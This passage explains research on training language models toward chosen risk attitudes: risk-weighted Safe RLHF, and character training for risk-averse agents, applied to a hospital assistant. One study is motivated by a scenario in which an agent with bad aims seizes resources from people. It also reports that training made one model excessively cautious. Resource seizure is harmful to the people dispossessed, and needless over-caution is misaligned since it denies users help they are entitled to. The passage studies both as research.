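A hospital may want to give every response some weight, with more for the worse ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, developed a training method that works with any spectral risk measure, and tested it with six of them and with value at risk. The method builds on Safe RLHF, which makes responses as helpful as possible while keeping their average harm below a limit. The new version ranks each model's harm scores from mildest to worst and compares the new model's score with the original model's at each rank. It then weights the improvements by a chosen risk spectrum and requires their total to reach a set amount. This total leaves out ranks where the new model is worse, so reaching the set amount guarantees lower weighted harm only if the weighted losses at those ranks add up to less than that amount.

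One of their spectra gives position q the weight (1 + λ)q^λ, where q runs from 0 for the mildest harm to 1 for the worst. The risk function r(p) = p^(1+λ) produces the same weighting. For example, when λ is 1, the weight is 2q and the risk function is r(p) = p². A hospital that had chosen an exponent could therefore, in principle, ask a developer to train for it.

Chittepu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and used the harm-scoring model from training to judge which responses were safe. The original model gave safe responses 55% of the time, and ordinary Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. Training on expected shortfall reached 97%, and three other spectra that emphasise the tail reached about 96%. The researchers describe the improvement over Safe RLHF as consistent, but two of their seven versions did worse. Weighting all positions equally gave 92%, and value at risk,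 which concentrates on a single position, gave 88%.

Training on expected shortfall also produced the kind of conflict that Models A, B and C illustrate. Compared with Safe RLHF, it made the worst responses less harmful but raised average harm and lowered helpfulness scores. A risk-neutral deployer who cared only about harm would prefer the Safe RLHF model, while a deployer who cared only about the worst responses would prefer the model trained on expected shortfall.

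The version trained with r(p) = p² was less successful. It scored no better than Safe RLHF on that same risk function, with a difference of −0.49 and a standard deviation of 11.59 across three training runs. Training a model with a chosen risk function therefore does not ensure that it will score better on that function.

A further test used harmful requests from a separate collection, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. One tail-weighted version, which used an exponential spectrum, gave a less harmful response than Safe RLHF 28.0% of the time and a more harmful one 19.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The evenly weighted version showed no advantage. Emphasising the tail may therefore help with unfamiliar requests, but the evidence comes from one small model and an automated judge.

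### Writing caution into an agent's character

The third method changes how an agent gambles. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make models cautious about their own resources. They reasoned that a risk-neutral agent with bad aims might try to seize resources from people, but a very risk-averse one might accept a small, certain payment to cooperate.

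The researchers wrote a short "constitution" in the first person, with statements like "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They put it in the instructions of one copy of a model, the teacher, but not in those of another copy, the student. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, many times over, and training pushed it towards answers the teacher would have been likely to give. None of the questions used the multiple-choice format of the later tests.

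The target was a curved utility function, u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is the change in the agent's resources in dollars. An agent with this function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. The curve is almost flat beyond a few hundred dollars, so the agent values the same chance of a billion dollars at only about $69. A chooser with r(p) = p² would value either gamble at a quarter of the prize. Very few people would want an agent with the curved utility function to manage their savings, but the function suits an agent that people hope to satisfy cheaply.

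The table gives the share of choices that matched the target when the stakes ranged from medium to astronomical. For each model, it shows the result under the most successful of twelve constitutions.

| Model | Before training | After training | Constitution in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% |
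| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% |

Training worked well on the two Gemma models and much less well on the Qwen models in this format. Putting the constitution in the prompt worked on all four. Liu and colleagues had little success with prompting, but their model was much smaller and their prompt gave only a risk level, while the constitution describes how to choose. A deployer that can't retrain a commercial model could try such a description first, but the caution may disappear if someone removes or overrides the instructions.

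Character training also made the most responsive model, Gemma-4-31B, too cautious. Its share of correct choices on questions designed to catch excessive caution fell from 82% to 62%. When the same model was instead trained with an older method, on worked examples of the target attitude, it matched the target 89% of the time and got 99% of the questions about excessive caution right. Character training had an advantage on the Qwen models when the researchers changed the format, for instance by hiding the decision inside a longer piece of work. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended side effect.

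Under the constitution, the agent should be cautious with its own resources but follow a user's risk preferences when handling the user's. Gemma-4-31B seems to have learned this distinction. Its share of choices matching the cautious target rose from 23% to 81% when it managed its own computing time, but only from 21% to 26% when it managed a user's money. The model trained on worked examples applied the cautious attitude to users' money 81% of the time. Gemma-4-12B separated the two cases less well, and its share of cautious choices with users' money rose from 23% to 57%. Dhoot and colleagues count that as successful transfer, but a user who wanted the highest average return could reasonably object.

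### Who sets the default and the limits

One model with a reliable setting for risk attitude could serve both bold and cautious patients, so a hospital wouldn't have to pay to run both Model A and Model B. But the man with the chest pain may never open the settings. The assistant would then advise him using the default, so whoever sets the default chooses the risk attitude for him and for every other patient who doesn't change it.

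A hospital that keeps the developer's default is still choosing a risk attitude. GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly risk-neutral on small gambles, and Kimi K3 is somewhat more cautious when choosing on behalf of people. Neither would satisfy someone who accepts Buchak's cautious default for people whose risk attitudes are unknown. If the hospital prefers to defer to its patients as a group, it could survey them, use their average risk attitude as the default, and let individuals change it.

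For those who think the deployer's attitude should govern, an adjustable model makes the hospital's authority more real and its responsibility harder to deny, because the hospital can no longer say that the model came that way. Dhoot and colleagues' constitution gives deployers some of this authority. It lets the developer or operator change how cautious the agent is with its own resources, but leaves the user in charge of the user's resources.

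The constitution doesn't mention third parties, and a user has no authority to accept risks on their behalf. The hospital could give the assistant two settings, one for losses to the user and another, which the user can't change, for losses to anyone else. Gemma-4-31B treated its own resources differently from a user's money, which suggests that a model might learn such a distinction, but none of these studies tested this with bystanders.

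A defender of risk neutrality has less to change, because many frontier models are already close to risk-neutral on small gambles. They are more risk-averse on large ones. At $10 million, even GPT-5.6 Sol would give up about $800,000 on average to avoid the gamble. An organisation that faced thousands of independent gambles of that size would almost certainly end up with less money if its agents did this, so it would need to make them less risk-averse.

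The hospital has to check that the model stays within any limits the hospital sets. Each setting produces its own outcome distribution, so a model with five settings needs as much testing as five models. If it takes about 23,500 cases per model to distinguish two rates of rare disaster, checking all five settings to that standard would take nearly 120,000 cases.
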